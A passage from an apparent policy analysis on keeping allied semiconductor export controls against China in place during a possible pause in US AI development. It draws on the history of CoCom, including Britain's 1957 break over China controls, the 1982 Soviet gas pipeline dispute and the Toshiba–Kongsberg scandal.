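Congress is trying to make the policy more consistent. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three bills due to be added to the annual defence bill, would ban selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, though Washington could still approve H200s. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or regular inventories for advanced chips sent abroad.

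Allies have reason to wait and see. Nvidia lobbied against a similar bill in 2025 with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill. According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration again in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions. Even if Congress passes all three bills, their restrictions could last for very different periods. If the president signed them on 31 December 2026, the minimum ban on Blackwell sales would end in mid-2028, while the March text of the MATCH Act would restrict ASML until the end of 2031.

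A pause in late 2028 could therefore begin with Dutch companies still under restrictions and Nvidia free to apply for licences. If American companies had also cut their purchases, Nvidia would have chips to spare and a strong reason to apply. The H200 policy would limit its sales to China a little, because China's quota would shrink as American purchases fell.

### What happened in CoCom

Western governments coordinated their exports to communist countries for 44 years through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and six Western European countries, including the Netherlands, set it up in Paris in 1949. Japan joined in 1952, and there were 17 members by the end of the Cold War. They agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell without the committee's permission, and any member could veto a change to the lists or an exception for a particular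 sale. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the lists itself.

The United States used aid and threats to hold CoCom together. Western Europe was receiving American aid under the Marshall Plan when CoCom began, and a 1951 US law provided for ending aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. No president cut off aid under that law. Washington often accepted a shorter list of controlled goods than it wanted, as in 1954, when Britain led a successful campaign to cut the list.

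Exceptions made the veto easier for members to accept. Members asked for hundreds a year in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better, and the United States asked for more than anyone else. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, members largely stopped granting exceptions for exports to it for most of the 1980s. They applied the controls more strictly when they felt more threatened, and American behaviour influenced both their strictness and their sense of threat. If allies took an American slowdown as a sign that AI was less urgent, they could relax their controls, as members did in the 1970s.

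Britain's break with the United States over trade with China is the clearest case of an ally abandoning shared controls. During the Korean War, CoCom's members adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. After the war, Britain thought the difference pointless, since China could get many of the same goods through the Soviet Union. It dropped the extra controls in May 1957, less than five years after the members had set up a separate committee to run them, and Japan and others soon followed. The United States kept its own embargo on nearly all trade with China until 1971.

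**The gas pipeline.** President Reagan banned exports of American equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline in December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American designs, and European governments defied the extension. Most of this equipment was not on CoCom's lists, so the ban went beyond what the allies had agreed.

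Reagan had meanwhile lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, and in July 1982 he offered to extend the grain agreement for another year. His administration argued that buying grain cost Moscow foreign currency, while a pipeline would earn it. European leaders thought he was protecting American farmers at the expense of European engineers, and Dutch ministers now see H200 exports in much the same way. Reagan withdrew the pipeline ban in November, less than five months after extending it. CoCom survived the dispute, and in 1984 its members agreed to tighter controls on computers.

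**Toshiba and Kongsberg.** Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, sold a Leningrad shipyard machine tools that could shape large propellers very precisely. To get its export licence, it described the tools as a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba's denials. The scandal became public only in 1987.

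A Japanese court gave two executives suspended sentences and fined the company about $16,000 over a contract worth about $17 million. The US Congress was much harsher and banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan then lengthened its prison terms for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. Analysts still disagree about how much the machines helped Soviet submarines, which had begun to get quieter before the deliveries. For a pause, the most important detail is that more than four years passed between the first deliveries and the scandal.

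CoCom differed from today's chip controls in several ways, some of which favour cooperation now.

| | CoCom | Chip controls today |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to watch | Thousands of companies in many industries | A few large companies for the most important products |
| Sales at stake | A few per cent of members' exports | About 20% of ASML's sales and 34% of Tokyo Electron's |
| Target's power to retaliate | Small for most members | Large, because China dominates supplies of several metals |
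| Danger to allies | Soviet forces stationed in central Europe | A direct threat to Taiwan and Japan, a distant one to the Netherlands |
| American aim | Keep a military lead | Use up a lead in AI |

The last and most serious difference is that a US slowdown would ask allies to protect an advantage that the United States was choosing to use up. CoCom's members accepted losses to preserve a Western advantage while the United States kept building new weapons. A nine-month pause could also tolerate far fewer leaks than CoCom could, because setting the Soviet Union back by several years was useful even if some machines got through.

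### What would make cooperation last

For a pause of about a year, the most important step is to settle the terms before it begins. Allies could agree to keep their controls for a fixed period that runs past the planned end of the pause, so that none has to make an unpopular decision midway through. A written end date would also help ASML's customers keep their orders. An informal understanding between current leaders might not survive until the pause starts, because Taiwan elects a president in January 2028, South Korea elects a parliament that April, and the United States elects a president that November.

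Washington would need to accept restrictions like those it asks of its allies. Congress could extend the ban on Nvidia's best chips to the H200 and keep it in place for as long as the controls on ASML. That would address the strongest Dutch complaint and reduce China's compute during the pause faster than another restriction on lithography machines would.

The allies would also have to update the controls as companies design new products. ASML planned to start shipping another immersion machine, the NXT:1965i, to China by the end of 2026. John Moolenaar compared the machine with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the American limits. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) calls the planned sales a major loophole. A fixed list might remain effective for a year, but over three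 years companies would have time to design products that it doesn't cover.

In a longer pause, the allies would also need a way to share the losses from Chinese retaliation. The world produced less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium in 2024, so governments could store a year's supply without great expense. Rare-earth magnets are harder to stockpile because factories need many different kinds. According to Digital Pakistan, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The group already works on mineral supplies, and its members could promise to share their stocks with any country that China punished for its export controls. Beijing would then gain less by singling out one country.

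Over three years, Chinese companies would replace more foreign tools and memory with their own. ASML and Samsung would then have fewer Chinese sales to lose, but the controls would also do less to slow China. An ally might reasonably ask to review the controls each year. If the United States kept buying chips and could show that the pause was producing useful safety research, most allies would have little to gain by dropping the controls. If it had cut its purchases and had no results to show, the Dutch and South Korean governments would have to choose between leaving factories idle at home and allowing sales to willing buyers in China.
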